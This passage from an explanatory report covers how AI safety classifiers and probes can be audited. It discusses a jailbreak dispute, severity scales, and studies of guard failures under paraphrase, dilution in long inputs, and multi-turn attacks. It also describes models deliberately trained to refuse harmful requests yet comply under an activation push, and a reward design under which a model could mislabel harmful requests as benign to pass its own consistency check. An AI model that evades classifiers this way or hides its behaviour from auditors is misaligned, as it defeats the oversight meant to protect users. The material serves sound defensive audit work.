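During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that any security problem that nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations know what to fix first. CVSS is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses for this purpose.

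When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed a scale with four parts, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only on narrow targets | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
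| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In a fuller draft from early July, Anthropic adds up the four scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the level given by the sum, for example if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

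The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's review is right, every model tested could do the same work, so the Amazon finding also gets CJS-0, even though Moussouris found the bypass easy. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and also ran the comparison that produces the zero. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, since a company that advertises its resistance to attack has a reason to understate severity. They want published rubrics and appeals to an independent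 expert, and eventually an outside clearing house that would grade reports and coordinate fixes.

If graders compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already get from other companies' models, one company's weak safeguards also lower the score of every jailbreak elsewhere. The lower scores may accurately reflect the added risk at the time, but they give each developer an excuse to leave a gap open because another developer has left one too.

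The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

### Does one narrow gap condemn a system?

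There is a reasonable case for giving Amazon's bypass some weight. Anthropic says that testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, yet Amazon reported the bypass two days after launch. When new testers find a gap that quickly, the earlier ones probably missed others too. A demonstration also shows only the minimum a technique can do. Amazon's researchers found minor vulnerabilities, which doesn't rule out a worse result from the same approach on a harder target.

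A rule that disqualifies a system for any gap would fail every system anyone has tested thoroughly. It would treat Fable 5 the same as models that can be broken for under $300, ignoring how much effort an attack takes, which red-teaming is meant to measure. Withdrawing the better-guarded model might also send both attackers and defenders to the worse-guarded ones.

An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Testers could apply the reported technique to tasks that Fable 5's underlying model can do and weaker models can't. If the classifiers still block those tasks, the gap is an error at the edge of the safety margin. If they don't, it is a serious failure that showed up on an easy example. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models addresses only whether the outputs in Amazon's report were dangerous. The company says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos,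 and the government's testers thought well of the safeguards, but neither statement comes with results on harder tasks.

On the public evidence, the finding was a good reason to demand a quick investigation, but not to withdraw a whole model. The new classifier also looks like a doubtful tradeoff. If any of eight models would write the same code, blocking it on Fable 5 prevented little harm and subjected programmers to false alarms. The severity scale barely addresses the government's complaint about Anthropic's slow response. Graders may raise a jailbreak's level if no quick fix exists, but the score doesn't depend on how long the developer actually takes to fix it.

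## The case for inspecting the gate

After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, the argument was about how dangerous the model's answers were and whether other models could have given them. Anthropic's public account doesn't give the classifiers' scores for those requests, though anyone with access to the classifiers could have checked them quickly. If the scores were just below the threshold, a slightly lower threshold would have caught the requests. If they were far below it, the classifiers didn't recognise this kind of request at all, and similar requests were probably getting through too.

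The argument for inspecting the gate is that it is much simpler than the model behind it. Its scores show an auditor how far each input was above or below the threshold, while the answers show only which side it was on.

Gates range in size from a weighted sum, like the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, to a whole language model, like gpt-oss-safeguard. Even a probe's weights mean little to someone reading them, so in practice inspecting a gate means running it on chosen inputs, recording its scores, and overriding its decisions to see what changes.

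### What access lets an auditor check

Suppose two gates each block all 300 of an auditor's harmful test requests. By the 3/n rule, each misses fewer than about 1% of such requests. The scores can still show a difference between the gates. Say the average score is three standard deviations above the threshold on one gate and five on the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first gate misses about 1 request in 740 and the second about 1 in 3.5 million. These figures show which gate has less room for error, but they shouldn't be quoted as failure rates, because real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average and attackers look for the exceptions.

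One set of scores also gives the error rates at every possible threshold, so the auditor can judge whether the developer chose a sensible one. Researchers often summarise the scores as an AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A gate with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful inputs. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gate with an AUROC of 0.98 catches only about 35% of harmful inputs when its threshold is set to flag 0.05% of harmless inputs.

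The number of inputs just below the threshold matters too. If a gate fires on 0.05% of traffic and another 0.2% scores just below the threshold, a small upward shift in scores could make the gate fire five times as often. If the gate uses a probe, an update to the model whose activations the probe reads could cause such a shift.

With deeper access, the auditor can force the gate on or off regardless of the score and run every test input both ways:

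| | Gate forced off | Gate forced on |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful input** | What the bare model would have done | Whether the intervention prevents it |
| **Harmless input** | The normal answer | What a false alarm costs the user |

If H is the harm done by an answer, the harm that the control prevents is

$$\sum_{x:\; g(x)\ge t} \big[H(M(x)) - H(I(x))\big]$$

The sum covers only inputs on which the gate fires by itself, and firing on a request that the model would have refused anyway does not count in the gate's favor. In tests by Lee and colleagues, for example, Qwen 1.5 32B refused most harmful prompts without steering, so a gate on that model could fire on every harmful prompt and still prevent little.

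Forcing gates on or off also makes MC/DC testing of a stack of gates easier, because the auditor can set each gate directly instead of searching for a text that triggers one classifier and not another. Tests with a gate off can produce dangerous text, so the auditor should run them on an isolated copy of the system.

Logs extend the audit to live traffic. A useful entry records the score at each stage, the threshold, the versions of the gate and both models, the intervention, and how much text had already reached the user. With these entries, an auditor can count firings by subject, look for jumps after an update, and rerun old inputs through a new classifier. A log of firings alone omits misses, so the log should also include a random sample of exchanges in which the gate did not fire. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor can send a few hundred requests from an ordinary account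 and look for them in the log. Many of these checks need only scores and categories, which limits how many private conversations anyone has to read.

### Finding what a classifier missed

The worst misses may be far from the threshold. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, looked for them in the internal state of three open classifiers that label a prompt and its answer safe or unsafe. They trained small probes on that state to estimate the probability that a verdict breaks the deployer's written policy. A language model applying the policy supplied the correct labels.

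Each classifier gets two probes, one for each verdict. A "safe" verdict can be wrong only by letting something harmful through, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless, so the signs of error may differ. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons, which covered three classifiers, two datasets and ten random splits of the data. When a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it:

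| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the policy | Missed harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
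| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Beaver had the largest gain, but it also blocked almost five times as many harmless items on the first dataset. On live traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the extra blocking would outweigh the gain. An auditor, though, can leave the verdicts unchanged and use the same estimates to choose which "safe" verdicts people should check by hand, which finds misses much faster than sampling at random.

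Sandoval and Topcu also trained probes that saw only the classifier's score. In all twelve comparisons, these probes caught a smaller share of the missed harmful items, by 9 to 49 percentage points, because the classifiers had often scored those items as safe with high confidence. An auditor who examined only scores near the threshold would overlook such items.

Monitoring a gate's scores alone detects a change in traffic nearly as well as monitoring its internal state. Sandoval and Topcu gradually mixed new categories of harm into the traffic of Llama Guard 3. Their monitor, which reads the internal state, raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of incoming items. A standard statistical test on the scores also caught all 100, typically at 13.4%. The test raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, compared with 14 for the internal monitor. Misuse might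 occur in only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 items, far below both 11.5% and 13.4%, so neither method would detect a handful of skilled attackers.

These results also depend on the labels. The same language model supplied the labels for training the probes and judged the final verdicts. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the verdicts against human labels instead, average agreement improved in four of the six combinations.

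### Harmful requests and harmful answers

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to detect harmful requests scores this exchange at 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe answers scores it at 0.069. Both scores are right, but a developer would be wrong to report the first as evidence about the model's behaviour.

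Li and colleagues propose eleven checks to match each claim about a probe with suitable evidence:

| What is at issue | Checks |
|---|---|
| Does the probe predict what it is supposed to? | Its training examples represent the right property; it reads a middle-to-late layer, with results for other layers reported; it survives paraphrasing; it works on a category of harm left out of training; answer length doesn't explain its success; it works on real conversations; it beats a probe that sees only the raw input; it passes a comparison with shuffled labels |
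| How does it hold up under stress? | Testers alter the activations directly and report how far the AUROC falls, with no pass mark |
| Does the direction it reads cause the behaviour? | Three methods of intervening on the model agree about the size of the effect; removing the direction leaves other abilities intact |

The checks covered probes on four families of open models. Five of the eight prediction checks passed within the range tested, and the other three passed only in part. In the stress test, small changes to the activations reversed the ranking in all ten configurations, so unsafe items scored lower than safe ones. An ordinary user can't make such changes, so this doesn't show that a jailbreak written in text would work. The three intervention methods did not produce matching results for any of the four families.

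The choice of comparison also changed the conclusion. When the test prompts varied in whether they looked like an evaluation, the probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by 0.385 AUROC on average. They trailed the best safety classifier by 0.010 at predicting unsafe answers. In another test, answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama. The original experiment's evaluation prompts also carried item numbers that correlated with the labels, so a probe could have scored well by reading the numbers. An auditor given only a developer's headline AUROC could not find any of this.

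In a second study, Li and colleagues fixed the numbering and kept all versions of a request together in either the training or the test data. They trained new probes to predict, before the model began its answer, whether that answer would be unsafe. The AUROC was 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen. On harmful requests alone, the Llama probe still reached 0.973, so it was doing more than recognising harmful requests.

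A gate can predict behaviour if its developer trains and tests it on behaviour. The 0.983 result is limited evidence for this, because language models labelled the answers and the stress test covered only the older probes. Detecting harmful requests may be the right aim for a gate meant to screen requests, but its catch rate then doesn't measure the share of harmful answers it prevents. An auditor can measure that share by forcing the gate off.

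### Models that refuse but are easily changed

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models to fool an audit. They trained altered versions of three small open models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when someone adds a particular small vector to the activations at one middle layer. They then ran the same tests on the original and altered versions.

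On direct harmful requests, the altered versions looked at least as safe as the originals. A probe that separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly on the originals did so on the altered versions too, and so gave no warning. The differences appeared when the researchers interfered with the models:

| Test (original → altered) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
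| Complies with direct harmful requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Complies after a push in a direction found by search | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Complies after a push in a fixed harmful direction | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| Steps of harmful training needed to reach 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

The search is better evidence than the fixed push because the researchers had trained the altered models to respond to the fixed direction. The search used a limit on the size of the push but no information about that direction. Random pushes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the models weren't just sensitive to any disturbance.

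The tests that the altered models passed were fairly light, with 60 direct requests and 15 simple jailbreak prompts. The altered Llama failed 5 of the 15 jailbreaks and the original failed none, a gap that Jiang and colleagues attribute to chance. But their automated search for jailbreak text succeeded on 13 of 25 requests to the altered Llama and 4 of 25 to the original. A serious red team might well have noticed a problem with this model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on fixed lists of prompts than against testing a system by attacking it from outside.

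It also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Jiang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four were safety-trained. The fifth, Dolphin, was not, and it complied with 73% of harmful requests outright. Among the four, only Qwen 2.5 7B showed a clear effect. It complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push along its own refusal direction, 8 after a random push, and 9 with no push. Jiang and colleagues ran several tests on each of the four models, so one positive result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, though doubling the push widened the gap.

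An outsider using a hosted model can't directly change its activations, so this weakness matters most for models whose weights are public. It also matters for gated steering, because the control itself adds vectors to the activations. Auditors could test whether the safeguard ever makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests by forcing each steering vector on while sending such requests.

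Jiang and colleagues argue that examining outputs isn't enough, and Li and colleagues argue that detecting harmful input isn't enough. Both findings concern tests that measure something other than what the auditor wants to know. The probe that missed the altered models was good at telling refusals from harmful answers, but those models really were refusing, so no measurement of their undisturbed behavior could show how they would behave once disturbed.

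| What an auditor wants to claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The gate recognises harmful requests | Scores on labelled requests |
| The gate predicts harmful answers | Scores compared with labelled answers, including among harmful requests alone |
| The model stays safe if its activations or weights change | Making such changes and comparing them with random ones of the same size |

A different probe might have caught the altered models. At the last token of the prompt, their middle-layer activations looked almost exactly like those of an openly harmful model, even on requests they later refused. Li and colleagues trained behaviour probes that read activations at that position, but nobody seems to have tried them on models like these. Jiang and colleagues could see the resemblance because they had trained a harmful version for comparison, which few auditors will have.

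### A plan that an auditor can read

Activations are hard to interpret, so another approach is to have the model write its safety decision in words. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) trains models to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract secrets, and commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. The user sees only the answer, while the system logs the plan. Simple programs check whether the plan is valid, the label is correct, the action suits the request and the answer matches the action.

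During training, a safe answer with a correct plan earned 2 points, and a safe answer with a wrong plan lost half a point. This was meant to stop the model from refusing everything without understanding why. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it worked better than a reward that simply added up separate marks for the plan and the answer:

| | Marks added up | Answer rewarded only with a correct plan |
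|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 24.0% | 11.6% |
| Benign requests refused | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Correct threat label | 58% | 72% |
| Answer matches the plan | 65% | 80% |
| Valid plan | 63% | 83% |

The plan is useful for diagnosis because it lets an auditor tell a refusal caused by a wrong label from one that contradicts the plan. But one answer in five doesn't match the plan, so the plan isn't a reliable record of what the system did. Jampani and colleagues don't claim that the plan faithfully reflects the computation behind the answer.

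The reward also deducted 2 points for an unsafe answer if the plan was correct but none if the plan was wrong, so a model about to give a harmful answer scored higher on this part of the reward by labelling the request benign. Other parts of the reward favoured correct plans and may have outweighed this incentive. If they didn't, the log would record a harmful request as benign, the answer would match that label, and the consistency check would pass. An auditor should therefore check the labels on harmful requests separately. Editing the plan to see whether the answer changes with it would be equivalent to forcing a gate.

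### What access outside auditors have

Outsiders rarely get the access that most of these tests need. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic promised US government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around those models. The partners can test both before a broad release, with computing power from Anthropic and help from its staff. Anthropic also said it would share new safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks, so that others can test them independently.

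The promise is voluntary, and it doesn't specify whether testers will see scores, thresholds and logs or just send requests to the guarded model. Anthropic also doesn't describe what access the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had when it tested Fable 5's classifiers in June. The promise covers only designated government partners, whose interest is national security, so it doesn't help a biologist who wants to know why coursework keeps triggering the gate.

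Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Two law firms describe the scope of these audits differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the audits examine "model risks and mitigations", which would clearly include classifiers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the law and of the company's internal controls for compliance.

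The bill's wording favours the narrower reading. In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. Under that section, a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it applies mitigations for catastrophic risks, reviews whether they are adequate, and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The section doesn't mention classifiers or firing logs, and its thresholds are levels of model capability. An auditor could therefore examine the safeguards by checking them against the developer's own commitments. If the developer commits to a classifier with a stated catch rate, the auditor can ask for the scores behind that figure. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor may have little to check beyond whether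 the company followed its procedures, so a developer could make its audits easier by promising less.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the scope again, because it requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with biological weapons qualifies, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers mainly block help with attacks directed by people, so much of what they block may fall outside the audit. False positives also don't meet the definition.

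When an audit covers the safeguards, the auditor has a broad right of access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the signed law gives auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Under the Senate's version, a developer can require auditors to work on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result.

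The public will see less, because developers choose the redactions in the published report, within limits set by the law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points this out and notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The law also does not define "internal controls". A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the organisations that perform such audits, which might produce common standards for what they must inspect.

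### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers have a serious reason to keep the gate private. An attacker who sees the gate's score can keep every change in wording that lowers it, which isn't possible for one who sees only that a request was blocked. The stress test by Li and colleagues suggests that access to the gate's internals could help an attacker even more. Each outside auditor with a copy also adds to the risk of a leak.

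This is a good argument against publishing a classifier's weights or giving users its scores, but a much weaker one against confidential audits. An auditor can submit test inputs on the developer's machines and receive scores without holding a copy of the gate. Illinois's provisions for on-site review and redaction are already based on something like this arrangement.

Much of what the public needs to know is of little use to an attacker. False-positive rates by subject, the effect of forcing the gate on, and how often it fires each month don't reveal how to word a request to evade the gate. The exact threshold and a list of harmful prompts that scored just below it might reveal that, so they belong in the confidential report.

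Security engineers traditionally reply that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. That principle applies only partly here. A cipher's design can be public because its security rests on a secret key that the owner can replace. A classifier has no such key, and everyone expects it to have some holes, so secrecy makes attacks slower and harder. But attackers can still learn a lot by sending requests and watching which ones get through. If a gate is safe only while nobody studies it, an auditor should find that out before an attacker does.

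Under confidential access, the developer controls what the auditor sees. It could present a gate that differs from the one customers use, perhaps by accident after an update. The auditor can check for this by sending the same requests through an ordinary account and comparing the outcomes with the scores from the inspected copy. Limits on note-taking make that comparison harder, so an auditor should at least be allowed to keep the test inputs, the scores and the version numbers.

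## Do results carry over to untested inputs?

Test results show how one gate treated the tested inputs, and any claim about other inputs is an extrapolation. Planned tests extrapolate from a few hundred requests to the rest of a region of inputs, red-teaming extrapolates from the attackers who took part to those who didn't, and inspection extrapolates from recorded activations to new ones. Some gates work well on new inputs and others fail almost completely, and scores on familiar data are a poor predictor of how a given gate will do.

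### Gates on unfamiliar data

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, compared three signals for gated steering on collections of prompts that had played no part in building them. One was the single-layer gate from Conditional Activation Steering. Another, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to those of typical harmful prompts or typical harmless ones. Their own signal averages the cosine similarity between the prompt's final activation h and a refusal vector v over all L layers, and fires when the average is above zero:

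$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \cos\big(h_\ell(x),\, v_\ell\big)$$

On Llama 3.1, the single-layer gate fired on many ordinary maths problems, Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts, and the refusal signal separated the two groups most consistently. Scores on two maths tests indicate what the misfiring cost:

| | Llama 3.1, MATH500 | Llama 3.1, GSM8K | Qwen 2.5, MATH500 | Qwen 2.5, GSM8K |
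|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.8% | 74.6% | 47.2% | 82.9% |
| Conditional Activation Steering | 1.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 32.2% | 74.3% | 48.0% | 83.2% |

In the original tests by Lee and colleagues, models with the single-layer gate refused only about 2% to 7% of harmless prompts. That result gave no indication of a near-total failure on school arithmetic. However, Kwon and colleagues set up the rival method themselves, and they might have prevented the failure by including maths problems when they chose its threshold.

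The refusal signal caught 76.5% of harmful prompts on Llama and 80.6% on Qwen. The reported precision implies that it also fired on about 2% of harmless prompts on Llama and 0.6% on Qwen. The test data wasn't fully independent of the training data, because the final gate's training examples came from BeaverTails, which also supplied one of the four harmful test collections. Raising the threshold from zero to 0.2 reduced the share of harmful prompts caught to 56% on Llama and 1% on Qwen, so a threshold that works on one model may be useless on another.

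Detecting the refusal signal is also easier than what most gates have to do, since it only requires detecting whether the model is already inclined to refuse. With ALTSTEER, Llama's refusal rate went from 74.9% to 73.8% on BeaverTails and from 93.5% to 92.3% on another collection of harmful prompts. The method mainly made refusals more helpful by adding safe alternatives. The gate is probably most likely to miss harmful prompts that the model would answer, so its stability is weak evidence of how it handles them.

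Classifier guards have similar trouble with new data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public collections of malicious and harmless prompts. On fresh prompts from the same collections, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one collection at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one. The AUROC fell to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

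That drop in AUROC could mean a much larger drop in the share of malicious inputs caught. If the scores for harmless and malicious inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a gate that flags 0.05% of harmless inputs would catch about 68% of malicious ones at an AUROC of 0.996, but only about 8% at 0.912.

The probes had partly learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Eleven of the collections contained either only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by learning, for example, that text formatted like office email is harmless. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, didn't close the gap.

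This may explain why the results of other experiments on new inputs seem to conflict. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a guard on risk topics left out of its training and found only one notable drop, to 62.2% accuracy on copyright violations. But the test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so their style was familiar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 145 newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard overall, but its accuracy fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.3 points, so an auditor choosing between the two on public benchmarks would have picked the one that generalised worse.

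### Rewording, language and length

Paraphrasing an answer preserves its meaning, so it shouldn't change a guard's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to reword answers and ran six open guards on every version. Of the answers that a guard confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the guard scored as safe. Fewer than 1% of confidently safe answers had a paraphrase scored as unsafe.

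The first range needs some caution. One flip among many paraphrases is enough to count, so the rate depends on how many paraphrases the test includes. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few answers were in the unsafe groups. In addition, the model that wrote the paraphrases also judged whether they kept the meaning.

Retraining the guards to score paraphrases alike cut the average flip rate from 45% to 25% for Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for Granite Guardian. The benefit only partly carried over to styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk. In those styles, the guards' verdicts flipped less often than before on unsafe answers but more often on safe ones, where the flip rate rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian.

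Results in new languages are harder to interpret because the rules and culture often change along with the words. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated the test prompts for *BabelSafe* from local regulations in each of 13 language settings, rather than translating them from English. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had an F1 score of 0.85 on an existing multilingual benchmark, but it caught only 4% of BabelSafe's harmful queries phrased like professional or bureaucratic requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72% of them, but it received the relevant rule with each query, whereas Qwen3Guard relied on its fixed categories. Part of the gap therefore comes from rules and wording, and the overall averages can't show how much comes from language.

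Other evidence suggests that auditors shouldn't assume English is always the safest case. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) found differences of at most 1% between such languages and widely used ones for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both studies tested the models' own refusals, so separate guards may do worse. A guard can also wrongly treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data designed to stop a classifier from doing this.

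Length has a clearer effect. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short labelled passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to about 33,000 words. Across 15 guard configurations, the share of harmful passages caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. WildGuard's share fell from 86% to almost zero, and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 84% to 69%. When they filled the whole length with copies of the harmful passage, the average drop was only 18 points, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length itself. Splitting long inputs into chunks recovered part of the loss.

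Google DeepMind had to deal with this problem before using probes to protect Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained several designs to detect requests for cyberattacks. All but one of those below learned only from shorter inputs:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged |
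|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weights tokens by relevance) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, one variant | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Design selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

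All five designs perform similarly on short attacks. An auditor who tested only those couldn't have predicted that one design would miss nearly every long attack and another would flag most long harmless inputs. The selected design uses the highest score from any short window of text, so the rest of a long input can't dilute the score. This avoids training on long examples, which raised the training cost 22-fold. The design still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised.

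Results on conversations vary just as widely. ALTSTEER's gate fired on 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone and on 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports near-perfect AUROCs on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. Synthetic tests alone wouldn't have shown which guard would do well on conversations written by people.

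### When the gate changes

A result can also go out of date even if the traffic stays the same. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. By then, according to its announcement, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A test from June therefore describes neither the current gate nor the current intervention.

The reported 85% cut in biology fallbacks is a single figure across Anthropic's products, but the effect on each product's total fallbacks depends on what its users ask about. If biology causes a share s of a product's fallbacks and the other classifiers don't change, the total falls by 0.85s. Total fallbacks would fall by about 77% in a medical-education tool where biology caused 90% of them, but by only 8.5% in a coding tool where it caused 10%. An auditor therefore can't assume that the drop measured in one product applies to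 another.

Which old results still hold after an update depends on what the developer changed. If the developer only raises the threshold, every input that triggers the new gate would also have triggered the old one. Harmless requests that used to get through still will, so the auditor needs to repeat only the tests on harmful requests. After a lowered threshold, only the tests on harmless requests need repeating. Retraining gives no such assurance. A retrained classifier can redraw the boundary anywhere, even though Anthropic's diagram of the August update shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end of a line. The classifier that Anthropic retrained after the June recall, for instance, raised more false alarms on routine coding.

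Anthropic's announcement gives no catch rate on harmful requests for either the old or the new biology classifier. An auditor with access to both could run a paired test, sending each the same harmful requests and looking at the cases where they disagree. Suppose that, out of 3,000 requests, 12 get past only the new classifier and 2 get past only the old one. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the new one is probably worse at catching harmful requests. The auditor could then read those 14 cases to learn how it is worse.

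An audit report should therefore list the versions of the classifier, its rules and the two models, as well as the threshold, the date and the product tested. It should also specify which users the gate applies to. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several Claude models, so two people can send the same request to the same model on the same day and be subject to different gates.

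### Forecasting rare failures

Even if neither the gate nor the mix of inputs changes, a small test can miss failures that appear at scale. The 3/n rule limits how common such failures can be, but it uses only whether each test passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from the same sample by measuring how close each query came to failure. Their method has four steps:

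1. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries has p = 0.001, although a single try would almost certainly count as a pass.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts a nearly straight line for many distributions.
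4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, which is roughly where the worst of n queries should be, and convert that score back into a probability.

In symbols, with a and b taken from the fitted line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 49. A developer could predict this risk even if every answer in the original test was harmless.

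Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

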